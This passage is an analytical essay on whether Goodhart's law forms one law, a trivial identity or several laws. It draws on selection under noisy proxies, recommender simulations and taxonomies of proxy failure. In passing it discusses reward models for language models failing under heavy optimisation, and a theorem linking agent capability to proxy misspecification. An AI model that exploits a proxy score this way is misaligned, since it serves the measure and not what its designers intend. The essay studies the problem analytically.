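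The principle of natural selection has a fixed direction, since greater fitness always promotes a trait's spread. Its closest counterpart here is inflation, because independent error makes overrated candidates more likely to be chosen. Decline has no fixed direction and is more like the evolution of sex. Biologists have correct models in which sexual reproduction is advantageous and others in which it isn't, and they still have to find out which ones fit real species.

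Darwin's theory also included claims that could have turned out false, such as that natural selection is the main cause of life's diversity. A comparable claim about Goodhart's law might be that heavy-tailed noise causes most real declines, but the evidence from language models points mostly to systematic faults instead.

### The case for one law

One argument in defence of Goodhart's law is that a single theory of independent error predicts when a curve will rise, flatten or fall. Gui and colleagues also suggest a check for bounded true value that a selector could make before seeing any decline. The selector takes candidates known to be bad and plots the logarithm of the share that score above each level. If the line keeps getting steeper at high scores, true value should keep rising. A constant slope predicts a plateau, and a line that flattens predicts a return to the baseline.

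To support this, a defender would have to use such checks to predict the shape of the curve in several unrelated domains, and do so better than people who rely on local experience. Existing tests haven't shown this. The simulations by Gui and colleagues agree with the theory, but most were designed to satisfy its assumptions. With real reward models, Gui and colleagues predicted failures from the accuracy of the top-scoring answers, which is close to observing the failures themselves.

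The main obstacle to a single Goodhart law is dependence between error and true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has shown. The proxy was calculated as if the user's own tastes were ten times as firmly fixed as they were. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best version. The errors seemed to be heavy-tailed, as a defender of a single law would hope. But both scores depended on the same setting of the algorithm, so theorems that assume independent error could not have predicted the loss.

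A wider theory covers dependent errors, because in any fixed pool the best-of-n curve can fall only if the calibration curve does. But this is close to the claim that harder selection does harm when higher-scoring candidates are worse. The theory also doesn't cover manipulation, which changes the calibration curve.

One could also treat the law as a tendency. In a question-and-answer piece from the University of Bonn (2023), John and colleagues discuss whether Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's about the corruption of social indicators, is universal. They say that the pressure they describe is at work in all their cases, but that the measure need not become useless. This is more plausible than a law without exceptions. But if a proxy stays accurate, a defender can say that something offset the pressure, so the case is no evidence against the law unless someone can measure the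 pressure separately from its effects.

### The case that the law is trivial

A sceptic can accept all the theorems and still reply that the domains share only the mathematics. A similar problem arises in biology with the Price equation, a statistical identity that describes how the average of a trait changes under selection. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about the causal structure. The same is true of the identity that divides a gain in score into true value and error. If the error among a firm's hires is 10 points above average, the arithmetic is the same whether the cause is luck, lenient marking or fraud.

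On this view, the plant breeder, the hospital manager and the AI developer share some algebra but must learn what to do from their own fields. The law would be trivial only if people who know the local facts learned nothing from the theorems, and that seems wrong. A personnel manager could know exactly how often examiners make gross mistakes and still not realise that a larger pool might give a worse hire, just as a naturalist could know a species' mating habits without seeing why its sex ratio should be even. Most selectors would probably also be surprised by the earlier example, in which removing error for outstanding candidates made the highest scores less trustworthy. The sceptic has a stronger case in denying that such results can be used to predict what will happen in a domain nobody has studied.

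### The case for several laws

Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that people have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. Their wind examples show how different the mechanisms can be within one domain. A gauge may read low in strong winds, and a better gauge would help with this problem but not with the next two. A rule learned near the ground fails above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relation between height and wind speed changes. A company that builds many windmills in one place may slow the wind there, even if it has measured and understood everything correctly.

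The formal work also suggests that there are several laws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's version depends on the tail of the error distribution. Marklund and colleagues also write that their result formalises Goodhart's law, but their theorem concerns the agent's capability and how much information the proxy carries about what the designer wants. Neither theorem follows from the other. To defend a single law, someone would have to derive both from a more general result that still makes definite predictions.

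Majka and El-Mhamdi's classification gives the pluralist less help than it seems to. Besides the benign outcome described earlier, they define three others by what happens as selection gets stricter:

- *No Goodhart*: the correlation stays positive and true value approaches its maximum.

- *Weak*: true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: true value falls to its minimum.

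These categories describe results rather than causes, and their definitions overlap. Independent Gaussian error counts as both benign and no Goodhart, because the correlation tends to zero but never reaches it. The weak law covers both curves that level off and curves that return to the baseline, so it doesn't separate harmless from harmful selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called the return to the baseline strong. The number of laws therefore depends partly on how the categories are defined.

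A pluralist would have to show that the divisions help a selector, for example by indicating which remedy will work. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories do this better than a classification by outcomes, since re-marking an exam corrects an examiner's mistake but not an answer that the applicant bought. Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge that their mechanisms often occur together, and that an adversary may work by making ordinary regressional error worse. For example, an applicant who sits the same test at ten firms and reports only the best score manipulates the measure by selecting for luck.
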